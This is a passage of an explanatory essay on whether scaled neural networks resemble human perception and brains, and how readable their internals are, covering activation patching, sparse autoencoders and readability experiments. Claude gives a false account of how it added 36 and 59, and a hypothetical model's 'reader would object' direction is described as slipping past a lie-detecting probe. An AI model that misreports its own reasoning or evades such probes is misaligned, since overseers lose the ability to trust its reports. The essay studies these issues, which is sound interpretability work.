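Early layers matched the fast responses and late layers matched the slow ones. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that the order of a model's layers may correspond to stages of human sentence processing.

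As with similarity scores, models with more layers have more chances of a good fit by accident. This may add to the advantage of large models, but the smooth trends in the table make it unlikely to explain the whole result. Which layer fits best can also depend on the method used to read the layers. For one set of brain responses to words, the first fifth of the layers fitted best with the logit lens, but the last fifth fitted best with a variant that adjusts the step for each layer.

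The result still shows behavior and representation diverging, but in the opposite direction from the vision studies. As a language model grows, its predictions fit readers less well, yet human-like expectations remain available inside it. Its later layers then change those expectations, so an auditor who found them in a middle layer would learn something about the model, but not what it would write next.

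### Brain recordings and the size of a vector

Other researchers predict human data directly from a model's activations instead of from surprisal. By this method, larger language models often look more like the brain. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 fMRI studies published since 2023. In one, Antonello and colleagues found that the fit to brain activity rose with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling added about the same amount. Two other studies also found that larger models fitted better.

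Larger models also produce longer activation vectors, and each number in a vector is another predictor for the regression. Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, asked how much of the improvement comes from the extra predictors alone. They used vectors from 25 trained models, ranging from 768 to 9,216 numbers long, to predict three sets of reading times and two sets of fMRI recordings. Fit rose significantly with model size in three of the five datasets and showed no clear trend in the other two.

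They then repeated the exercise with Pythia, a family of models whose developers released both untrained and trained copies. The untrained copies have random parameters and have learned nothing about language, but their fit still rose significantly with model size in four of the five datasets, whichever layer the researchers used.

An untrained network's activations can help predict reading times and brain activity on new data because they still depend on the text. They are scrambled functions of the words so far, so they carry traces of things such as how far the sentence has progressed, and reading times and brain activity also change over the course of a sentence. More activations give the regression more chances to find a useful trace. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which the position and length of sentences accounted for most of what an untrained version of GPT-2 could predict.

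Trained Pythia models did fit better than their untrained copies. Lin and colleagues measured how much training improved the fit over an untrained copy of the same size, in models of up to 66 billion parameters. The improvement shrank as the models grew, and on most datasets it fell to zero at a few billion parameters, so by this measure larger models were less like people.

The reversal is less certain than the disappearance of the advantage. When the baseline is a large untrained network, its thousands of activations may happen to account for some of the same human data that trained activations would. The remainder credited to training could then shrink even if the trained representations had not become less human-like. AlKhamissi and colleagues, whose work Lin and colleagues describe, used a different control, selecting the same number of units from every model, and found that model size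 did not affect the fit.

The reviewers nonetheless conclude that larger and more capable models tend to match the brain better, although neither size nor skill at predicting words fully explains the match. Vector size alone does not easily explain some of the evidence in their review. Antonello and colleagues found that longer vectors could make brain prediction worse when the model had not become more capable. However, Lin and colleagues note that earlier studies had not used untrained controls for models above 1.6 billion parameters, the range where the question matters most.

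The amount of training text may matter less than the size of current models suggests. López-Cardona and colleagues report that Hosseini and colleagues found GPT-2 models trained on 100 million words matched brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. A child hears about 100 million words in ten years, by the earlier estimate. Further training made the models better at predicting text but did not noticeably improve their match to brain activity. The image networks showed a similar pattern.

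### Training a model on human choices

Training a model on human choices is a more direct way to make its behavior more human-like than increasing its size. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 trained further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts contained more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people.

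Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose data they had held back from training. On the logarithmic measure described earlier for odd-one-out choices, its average penalty was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama model and 0.56 for the specialized models psychologists had built for particular tasks. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with about 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialized models. Centaur also predicted choices well when the story around a task changed, for example when magic carpets replaced spaceships.

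Centaur's activations also predicted fMRI recordings of people making decisions more accurately than the original Llama's did, although its further training included no brain data. Longer activation vectors cannot explain the improvement, because both models have the same number of units. This result is some of the best evidence that making a model's behavior more human-like can also make its representations more human-like. However, it concerns the effect of training on human choices, not the effect of scale.

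Critics doubt that Centaur produces its answers as people do. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, tested it on tasks where human limits are well known. In a test of short-term memory, it could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually recall about seven. When asked for reaction times, it could give a time of one millisecond, which is impossible for a person. A model with human-like mechanisms should have had these limits without needing examples of them.

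In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the task description or replaced it with misleading instructions, and Centaur still predicted people's original choices better than specialized models on some tasks. Centaur may therefore have relied partly on patterns in the sequence of answers. For example, people often repeat their last choice, and a model can learn to predict this without understanding the experiment.

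Centaur is an extreme case of the imitator in the earlier example with Bayes's rule, because it was trained to match people in experiments like the ones in the test. The brain recordings are more informative, because Centaur was not trained to predict them. But it predicted brain activity only modestly better than the original Llama, which already predicted some of it.

### When the two measures part

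Human-like behavior and brain similarity are most likely to rise together in small or lightly trained networks. In the vision curves, neural predictivity rises by 0.12 and behavior by 0.31 between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ operations. Over the next thousandfold increase, neural predictivity rises by only 0.04 and behavior by 0.21. Once a network's neural predictivity is close to its plateau, an improvement in behavior is therefore much weaker evidence that its representations have become more brain-like.

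A possible reason is that the two scores require different information. A classifier can name an object using only the directions in a network's activations that separate one category from another, but predicting a brain area requires information about everything the recorded neurons respond to. The V4 and IT recordings are of responses to images in which objects varied in position, size and pose. Representing the viewing angle does not help a network that is trained to recognize a camel from any angle, but some neurons may respond to it. The network could therefore keep improving at naming camels without predicting those neurons any better. Researchers could test this by checking whether large networks fail mainly at predicting neural activity that changes with pose.

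For language models, the effect of scale depends more on which layer is tested and what researchers control for. Larger models predict reading times less accurately from their final layer, but equally or more accurately from their middle layers. They also appear more similar to the brain, but most of this gain disappears once researchers account for the size of the vectors. Two studies of the same models could therefore correctly report opposite effects of scale.

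Someone judging a particular model would need both measurements from that model, along with results for an untrained copy. Extrapolating from published trends is risky because current models are far larger than the ones researchers studied. The largest network that Gokce and Schrimpf trained had about 300 million parameters, and the language models in the reading studies had at most 66 billion. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has about six times as many.

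## How to check whether the same behavior comes from the same computation

A similarity score shows which inputs two systems treat alike, but not how either system gets from an input to its output. To find that out, researchers propose an account of the computation that names its intermediate results. They then look for activations that seem to carry one of those results, alter them, and check whether the output changes as the account predicts.

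Suppose a network takes three numbers and outputs (*a* + *b*) × *c*. It might add *a* and *b* and then multiply by *c*, or it might compute *a* × *c* and *b* × *c* separately and add them. Both methods give the same output for all inputs, such as 20 for 2, 3 and 4. An experimenter finds a group of units that seems to hold an intermediate result. She runs the network on 1, 6 and 5, records the activations of those units, and copies them into a run on 2, 3 and 4.

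| What the units hold | Value copied in | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| The sum *a* + *b* | 7 | 7 × 4 = 28 |
| The product *a* × *c* | 5 | 5 + 12 = 17 |
| Nothing the network uses | Any | 20 |

This technique is called activation patching. A cruder test, ablation, sets the units to zero or to their average value, which can show that they matter but not what information they carry. Both tests can mislead. The output may stay at 20 because the network also computes the same result elsewhere, or it may change only because the altered activations are unlike any the network normally produces.

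Researchers can also go wrong when choosing which units to test. *Representation biases* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that common methods such as RSA and linear regression may capture some features of a computation better than others. A researcher who relies on these methods to choose units could miss an important step.

Interventions work well for comparing two networks. To compare a network with a person, we still have to rely on less direct evidence about the person, such as how long a pupil takes to multiply 23 by 99.

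### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the center, and outputs the pixel's color, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Researchers can also draw a picture of the responses of each hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output).

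The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the parents' networks to produce the next generation. The site set no target, so users followed whatever they found interesting. Kumar and his co-authors rearranged the evolved network into ordinary layers without changing its computation. They then gave a second network the same layout and random starting weights (its parameters), and trained it to copy the skull using gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

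The two networks produce skulls that look the same, but their hidden units differ. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network shows no such symmetry before its final layer, and many of its units produce fine, irregular patterns that look nothing like a skull.

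Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, such as one for each side of the skull. It is entangled because mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other. For example, changing the hair color in a generated portrait also changes the leaves in the background. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which the network has one mechanism for each concept, reuses it wherever the concept applies, and keeps different concepts independent.

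They tested this with a weight sweep, which varies one weight while holding the rest fixed and redraws the picture at each value. A one-dimensional picture shows why this works. Suppose brightness is *w*|*x*|, where *x* is the distance to the right of the center, so one weight controls both sides. A fractured version uses separate weights for positive and negative *x*. If all the weights are 1, both versions draw the same picture, with a brightness of 2 at *x* = 2 and *x* = −2. Raising *w* to 1.5 increases the brightness to 3 at both points, but raising one weight to 1.5 in the fractured version increases it at only one of them.

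In the evolved skull, sweeping one weight changed how far the mouth opened, and sweeping another made the skull wink. In the trained skull, every sweep produced meaningless distortions. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that representations that are equivalent under observation can still respond differently to intervention.

The trained network might have order that isn't visible in individual units, since a feature can be a direction that combines many units. Kumar and colleagues looked for such directions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. They also changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, while the evolved one still varied in meaningful ways.

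The comparison does not isolate the effect of gradient descent, because Picbreeder users had selected the evolved network's ancestors over many generations, which may have favored networks that vary in ways people find meaningful. Evolution toward a fixed target also seems to give worse results. Kumar and his co-authors cite earlier work in which the same evolutionary algorithm, run without human selection to reproduce a given Picbreeder image, produced networks with many more units and connections than the originals.

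### Later tests and the case of large models

Gradient descent does not always produce such disorder. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, turned the weight sweep into a score. They changed each nonzero weight slightly, asked a model that can interpret images whether the picture still showed a skull, and calculated

score = weights that pass / all nonzero weights

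They then looked for network designs that scored well after training by gradient descent. In one experiment, they kept the evolved network's pattern of connections and retrained most of its weights from random values, which produced partly reusable and symmetrical features. In another, they removed units that responded almost identically to others in the same layer, reducing a network from 5,477 weights to 343. The remaining features were clearer and more symmetrical. Three standard pruning methods that kept the same number of weights scored zero on all three test pictures. The best number of layers also varied by picture, and both shallower and deeper networks scored lower.

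Under this score, a weight that hardly affects the picture passes as easily as one that changes it meaningfully. The score therefore measures only whether the skull survives small changes, while the original sweeps also showed whether single weights controlled recognizable features.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to make gradient descent produce more regular representations. Two of the researchers, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, had also worked on the skull study. They trained a second network to compress the first network's activations and reconstruct them, and trained the first network to minimize

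task error + λ × reconstruction error

where λ sets the weight of the second term. Irregular activations are hard to reconstruct, so the first network has an incentive to avoid them. With this addition, a network that drew a butterfly developed visibly more regular hidden units, while its picture stayed nearly the same.

They also tested the method on a transformer, the design behind most language models, by training it to do division with numbers that wrap around after 96. The most effective version of the method cut the median number of training steps before the transformer could solve new problems from 98,000 to 8,000. With another version, the transformer solved the task in only one of eight runs. The faster learning suggests that regular representations are useful to a network, but it does not show that people could read them.

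Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large models are fractured in the way the skull network is, but nobody has yet shown this, and much of their evidence is behavioral. GPT-3 correctly counted nine things in all three trials when given a list of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but gave the wrong total in all three when the list was 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. Kumar and colleagues conclude that it used different procedures for the two lists. A single procedure could also fail on the second list if it got the wrong numbers from the animal words, and only an intervention could show which explanation is right. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but we can't tell from its correct answers whether it had one general procedure or more special ones.

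Sheppard and colleagues find the evidence on newer models mixed. Language models represent some topics, such as counts and days of the week, along simple, regular curves. But they cite a study in which GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to the prompt that did not affect its meaning. They suggest that a model may develop unified representations of topics with plenty of training data and fractured representations of rarer topics. If so, an auditor who found a tidy representation of a common concept could not assume that those of rare concepts would be equally tidy. They also cite Nick Cammarata's more optimistic *Neural networks are already clean* (2026), which suggests that networks are easier to understand than researchers had thought.

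### When the task determines the representation

The skull networks are a single pair, but the same separation of outputs from internals can occur very widely. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved this for two-layer linear networks, which compute hidden activations *h* from an input *x* and an output *y* from *h*:

*h* = *W*₁*x* and *y* = *W*₂*h*

Here *W*₁ and *W*₂ are tables of weights. Let *Q* be any transformation that can be undone by another, written *Q*⁻¹. Replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹ changes the hidden activations from *h* to *Qh*. The output does not change, because *Q*⁻¹ cancels *Q*:

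*y* = *W*₂*Q*⁻¹*QW*₁*x* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*

For example, suppose the activations of two hidden units are (1, 1) for a dog and (1, −1) for a car, so their cosine similarity is 0. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the activations to (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a similarity of 99/101, or about 0.98. The network now represents the dog and the car as almost identical, but its output for every input is the same as before. Two networks with identical hidden activations can also compute different things, because their outgoing weights can differ.

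Braun and colleagues showed how much a network's hidden activations can change without affecting its outputs. They arranged the activations for a set of items into the shape of an elephant. They also altered a nonlinear network of 1,024 hidden units that recognized handwritten digits, so that its activations for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

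Under some conditions, the task does determine the pattern of similarities among inputs. The table shows what happens when a linear network has the lowest possible training error and must also meet one further requirement.

| Further requirement | Does the task determine the similarities? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Lowest error on a second set of data | No |
| Least sensitivity to noise in the input | No |
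| Least sensitivity to noise in the weights | Yes |
| Smallest sum of squared weights | Yes |

Error on new data and sensitivity to input noise depend only on how the whole network maps inputs to outputs, which *Q* leaves unchanged. The size of the weights does depend on *Q*. If the first unit in the example has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, their squares add up to 2. After the change, the weights are 10 and 0.1, and their squares add up to 100.01. The new version is also more sensitive to noise in the outgoing weight. An error of 0.01 changes the output by 0.1 instead of 0.01, because the activation it multiplies is ten times larger.

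Even the last two requirements determine only the similarities, not the activations of individual units, and they can determine different patterns of similarity for the same task. A researcher who found different patterns in two such networks could not conclude that the networks did different things.

The proof shows which solutions exist but not which ones training finds. Many developers penalize large weights, and Braun and colleagues note that gradient descent may favor small weights even without a penalty. Trained networks should therefore be less arbitrary than the elephant example. The result is also compatible with Yamins and Nayebi's theorems, because those rely on kinks in units' responses and linear units have none.

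Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied thousands of networks trained in the usual way on memory and decision-making tasks and found that equally successful ones could have very different internal solutions. Researchers can also encourage such differences. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) penalized new networks when a linear map could predict their activity from that of earlier ones, and the new networks solved the same tasks with different internal dynamics. Conversely, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, in *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models*, found that models with similar representations did not always make similar predictions.

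### Two ways to add on a clock

Arithmetic shows more exactly how two computations can differ while giving the same answers. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) examined a small transformer that had learned modular addition for numbers that wrap around after 112. They found that the network represented numbers as positions on several circles and added their angles. Removing those circles made its answers much worse, while removing the other components did not.

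Each hour on a clock is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, so 9 + 5 comes to 2 on the clock.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) found that small changes in a network's design could lead it to use a different method, which averages the two positions instead of adding the angles. On a clock drawn as a circle with a radius of 1 and 12 at the top, 9 is at (−1, 0) and 5 is at about (0.5, −0.87). Their midpoint is about (−0.25, −0.43), in the direction of 7 o'clock, or 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420° again, so the answer is 2.

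When two numbers are exactly opposite on the clock, such as 10 and 4, their midpoint is the center, which gives no direction. The networks in these experiments avoided this problem because their circles had an odd number of positions, so no two were exactly opposite. They also used several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair that was nearly opposite on one circle could be closer together on another.

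An intervention could tell the two methods apart. In the simplest version of each, with a single circle, an experimenter could turn the intermediate result by 180° and see what the network answers:

| Method | Intermediate result for 9 + 5 | After the turn | Answer after the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding angles | 2 o'clock | 8 o'clock | 8 |
| Averaging positions | 7 o'clock | 1 o'clock | 2 |

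The averaging method still gives 2 because doubling the angle for 1 o'clock (30°) or 7 o'clock (210°) leads to the same position on the circle, 60°. Hardly anyone adds by averaging points on a circle, but someone who understands the method can predict this odd result.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Language models may also use unfamiliar methods for ordinary sums. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates that the answer is about 92. Another uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit must be 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model said it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the one and then added the tens, which is the method taught in school.

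An intervention could distinguish the two accounts. Researchers could change only the part of the network that handles the last digits, so that it responds as if they were 1 and 2. If the model carried the one, it would now have nothing to carry and should answer 83. If a separate path estimates the size of the sum, that estimate should remain about 92, and the model should answer 93.

The two paths in this case do different jobs, and together they give the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. Kumar and colleagues cite the case as a sign that models rely on collections of heuristics instead of one unified algorithm, but having two paths does not make the method fractured. It could be both unfamiliar and well organized.

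People also give false explanations of what they do. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, described a study in which shoppers were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behavior with a plausible cause, without being able to observe the actual one.

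Claude's explanation may have a similar origin, since its training text contains many descriptions of how to carry the one. In that sense, even its mistake about itself is human-like. But a person who has just added two numbers on paper can usually report the steps correctly, so the comparison is limited. Still, for both people and Claude, a fluent explanation is weak evidence about the computation behind an answer. An intervention can test whether the explanation is true.

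### Alien and illegible

A representation is alien if it uses concepts or methods that people do not normally use for the task. It is illegible if people cannot interpret it and make predictions from it. The two are easy to confuse because a researcher who looks only for familiar concepts will find nothing in either case.

Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on sequences of moves in Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap. The model never saw a board. *Emergent World Representations* reported that simple linear probes were poor at recovering whether a square held a black or a white disc from the model's activations, though more complex probes could do it. When the researchers altered the activations to change the contents of a square, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new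 board.

Neel Nanda (2023) later found that linear probes worked well with different labels. The model represented each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Suppose a direction in its activations has the value +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc then gives +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's, so it averages zero, as does a white disc. A linear probe for color would fail on that direction, even though the direction encodes the disc's owner precisely. This encoding suits the task because the rules are the same for both players, so the model can use the same calculations for each.

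Once Nanda found the right labels, anyone could read the code. This was an easy case because human players also think of discs as their own or their opponent's. Adding by averaging points on a circle is a stronger example of an alien method that people can understand.

Finding the code does not make the whole model predictable. Kumar and colleagues describe later research that found Othello-GPT updates its board with many narrow rules. One rule applies only if a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. Each rule is easy to understand, but predicting the model's moves might require keeping track of a great many of them.

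| | People can read it | People cannot yet read it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | The weight that opens the evolved skull's mouth | Much of the human brain |
| Alien | Addition by averaging points on a circle | Perhaps the skull network trained by gradient descent |

The last entry is uncertain because the trained skull network may contain a jumble with no simple description rather than an undiscovered alien method. Sheppard and colleagues point out that researchers do not yet understand representations well enough to tell a fractured one from one that is alien but good. The difference matters because a better search could uncover an alien concept, while a jumble might stay hard to read even after someone had described every part.

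Alien concepts still make an audit harder, because researchers have to choose a concept before they can train a probe to detect it. A model might lack a direction for "this statement is false" but have one for "this reader would object". That direction would respond to a lie told to an expert but not to the same lie told to a novice. A probe trained to recognize false statements could miss this direction, while one trained on examples labeled by each reader's reaction might find it easily.

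## How to test whether people can read a representation

Similarity to people is at best indirect evidence that a network is readable. Researchers can test readability directly by showing people how part of a network responds to some inputs and asking them to predict its response to new ones. This test doesn't depend on the network working like a person, so people could pass it even on a representation very unlike their own.

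### Predicting a unit's response

The standard experiment uses image networks and has four steps:

1. The experimenter chooses a unit and records how strongly each photograph in a large collection activates it.
2. A participant studies nine photographs that activate the unit very strongly and nine that activate it very weakly.
3. The participant sees two new photographs, one from each end of the range, and picks the one they expect to activate the unit more.
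4. The experimenter repeats this with other photographs and participants, and calculates the share of correct choices.

If the nine strong photographs show zebras, deck chairs and barber poles, for example, the participant might pick a striped shirt over a plain one. Guessing would score 50%, and complete understanding of the unit would score 100%.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran this experiment on 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses, about 76,000 of which passed quality checks. They thought scale might make units easier to interpret because a larger network has more of them, so fewer features might have to share one. Networks trained on more images had also made errors more like people's, perhaps because they relied on the features people use.

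Neither advantage appeared in the results. People chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network, although the networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and their training sets from 1 million to 400 million images. The newest designs scored slightly below GoogLeNet, the oldest. Networks that behaved more like people on the 2021 tests of shared errors were no easier to read. All nine networks are tiny by current standards, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but it counts against the idea that scale automatically makes networks easier to read.

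Even the 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new photographs came from the extremes of the collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two of the networks with slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, accuracy fell sharply. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. People had learned what activates a unit most, but not how it responds to the more ordinary pictures that make up most of what a network processes.

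The 50% baseline is also too low. Colin and colleagues repeated the experiment for two of the nine networks, but replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the activation range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. They could do this by elimination. If the weakly activating photographs all show corn, the new photograph without corn is the better guess.

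ResNet-50 originally scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. These scores are 23 and 26.4 points above the new baselines, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. But a higher baseline leaves less room for improvement, and both networks gain about 57% of the room available to them (23/40 and 26.4/46.4). A small difference in readability between two networks may therefore depend on how researchers correct for chance.

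### What predicted readability in newer networks

Colin and colleagues designed clicking and describing tests for their comparison, so that participants could not find the answer by eliminating a wrong option. They tested about 6,000 features from six networks and analyzed 13,400 responses from the 377 people who passed their checks. For each feature, participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated it, heatmaps showing where it responded in each photograph, and a computer-generated image designed to activate it.

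To score a click, let *p* be the share of the picture where the feature responds less strongly than at the clicked point, and *m* the share where it responds less strongly than its average. For a click on an above-average point,

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*) / (1 − *m*)

and for a click below the average, the score is 0.5 × *p*/*m*. Suppose a feature responds mainly to a dog's ear, so that 80% of the picture is below its average response. A click at the 95th percentile then scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.20, or about 0.88. A click on a point with an average response always scores 0.5, however much of the picture the feature covers.

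The researchers used CLIP to score how well each description matched the parts of the photographs where the feature responded most, and another network to score how similar people's descriptions of the same feature were to each other. The table gives the median scores, with clicks out of 100.

| Network | Learned from | Clicks (chance is 50) | Fit of descriptions (chance is 0.19) | Agreement between people |
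|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labeled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S | Labeled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | Unlabeled images | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | Images with captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | Unlabeled images | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |

ViT-B beat all four networks trained without category labels, which are more capable and more widely used. Colin and colleagues speculate that those networks may have developed features that work well but make little sense to people, but the experiment did not test this explanation. It also provides little evidence about scale, because ViT-S was the only smaller network. ViT-B did better than ViT-S on clicks but no better on the fit of its descriptions.

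Capability did not predict readability, but the evidence is weak because only six networks were tested. With so few, a correlation must reach about ±0.81 to be statistically significant. Correlations with the three readability scores ranged from −0.48 to −0.60 for accuracy in classifying images, and from −0.54 to −0.77 for performance in dividing a picture into labeled regions. None of these six correlations was significant, but all were negative, so more capable networks may well be somewhat less readable. The correlations were close to zero for a third task, which tested whether a network could tell which regions belong to the same object.

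Readability correlated with how well a model followed people's broad categories, but not with how closely it matched their perception in finer detail. On the THINGS data, agreement on broad categories correlated at about 0.85 with all three readability scores. On a second dataset, the correlations were 0.6 to 0.7 and not significant. Whether a model relied on the same parts of a picture as people do was almost unrelated to its readability. Knowing only that a vision model makes human-like errors or relies on the same parts of a picture as people do therefore gives little reason to expect readable features.

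The best predictor of the three scores was locality, meaning how concentrated a feature's response is in a small part of the picture. Its correlations with the scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.99. A feature that responds to an eye is easier to point at and name than one that responds faintly to a whole street scene. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on clicks. But the networks with local features may also be the ones that follow human categories, and six networks are too few to separate the two explanations.

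### Finding and describing features in language models

Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to look for readable features in language models too. Each feature's activation is a weighted sum of the model's activations plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up one direction per feature, each multiplied by that feature's activation. Training minimizes

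Σ(*x* − *x̂*)² + λΣ*f*

where *x* is the model's activations, *x̂* is the reconstruction, *f* is the feature activations, and λ sets how heavily to penalize them. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) showed that this works on a large commercial model. The researchers trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. Others responded to sarcasm, errors in code and deception.

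"Scaling Monosemanticity" checked features in two ways. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated how well a feature's description matched the text that activated it, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. The researchers also changed the feature's activation to see whether the output changed as the description implied. Tests in which people click on pictures cannot show whether a feature has this effect. The paper also warned against reading too much into a deception feature, because a model can represent lies without telling any.

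A description can pass one test and fail another. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, therefore use four, with a language model as the judge:

| Test | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Texts written to fit the description activate the feature more than random texts do |
| Responsiveness | Among existing texts, those that contain the concept activate the feature more than the rest |
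| Purity | The texts that activate the feature most strongly nearly all contain the concept |
| Faithfulness | Changing the feature's activation makes the model write more about the concept |

Responsiveness and purity can differ greatly. Suppose researchers describe a feature as "dogs" and test it on 10 texts about dogs and 10,000 others. The feature responds most strongly to 50 texts about tax law, then to the 10 about dogs, and hardly at all to the rest. If each dog text is paired with each other text, and *P* is the share of pairs in which the dog text activates the feature more, responsiveness is |2*P* − 1|. Here *P* is 0.995, so responsiveness is 0.99. To find purity, the researchers rank the texts from strongest to weakest activation, calculate the share of texts up to and including each dog text that are about dogs, and average those shares. Purity is only about 0.10 because the tax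 texts, which someone relying on the description would not expect to activate the feature, rank above all the dog texts.

Puri and colleagues found this kind of failure in published descriptions of units in Llama 3.1 8B. The descriptions had scored well on a common test in which a language model predicts a unit's activations from its description. Many still had low purity, and the 10% with the best prediction scores had lower purity than the full sample. Good descriptions were also harder to produce for sparse autoencoder features than for single units, even though sparse autoencoders are meant to make features easier to interpret. The judge is a language model and might recognize patterns that people would miss, so its verdict is only a proxy for legibility to people.

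### What the sampled features leave out

Even if every description of a feature were accurate, the descriptions would not show how much of a model people can read. Methods for finding features tend to pick out those that people can name, and researchers then test a sample of what the method found, so the score leaves out whatever the method missed.

Suppose a model refuses a request because parts of its activations add up to a "refuse" score of 10. Researchers test 100 randomly chosen features from a sparse autoencoder, and people can read 90 of them. The same proportion of all the features is readable, but the model relies more on the unreadable ones.

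| Part of the activations | Contribution to the score | Can people read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Readable features (90% of features) | 4.2 | Yes |
| Unreadable features (10% of features) | 2.8 | No |
| What the autoencoder failed to reconstruct | 3.0 | Nobody tested it |

The report would correctly state that 90% of features are readable, but those features account for only 42% of the score.

Real studies leave out similar parts. In 2024, the Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoders left up to 35% of the variation in the model's activations unexplained. In the 2026 vision study, the unexplained share ranged from 10% for SigLIP to 29% for ViT-S. A smaller unexplained share did not mean more readable features. SigLIP's features were among the hardest to read, while ViT-B had the most accurate clicks even though 28% of its variation was unexplained.

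Colin and colleagues chose to test the three features that mattered most to the network's answer on each of 559 images, excluding any that responded to more than 10% of all image patches. Focusing on important features guards against the problem in the example, but the excluded features may be harder to read because they respond so widely.

Some features may also be products of the autoencoder rather than of the network. A second autoencoder, trained from a different random start, recovered between 50% (CLIP) and 84% (DINOv2) of the original features. Counting only the recovered features changed the click scores by at most about three points, so unstable features do not explain the differences between networks. However, they make it harder to treat any one list of features as the network's own set of concepts.

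Better autoencoders may shrink the remainder, since Templeton and colleagues found that training error fell steadily as they used more computation. But they also found that rarer concepts needed larger autoencoders, and about 65% of the features in their largest one were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. A concept that a model uses only in unusual situations could therefore be among the last to appear, and an auditor might be looking for such a concept.

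Another reply is that the unexplained variation may not affect what the model does, since part of it could be noise or details that later layers ignore. Researchers can test this by replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measuring how much the output changes. A small average change would suggest that the unexplained variation matters little for ordinary behavior, but the change could still be large on a few important inputs.

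### Representations a model can put into words

The readable part of a model could also be small but unusually influential. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) argue that this is true of Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for representations of things a model is in a position to say, whether or not it goes on to say them.

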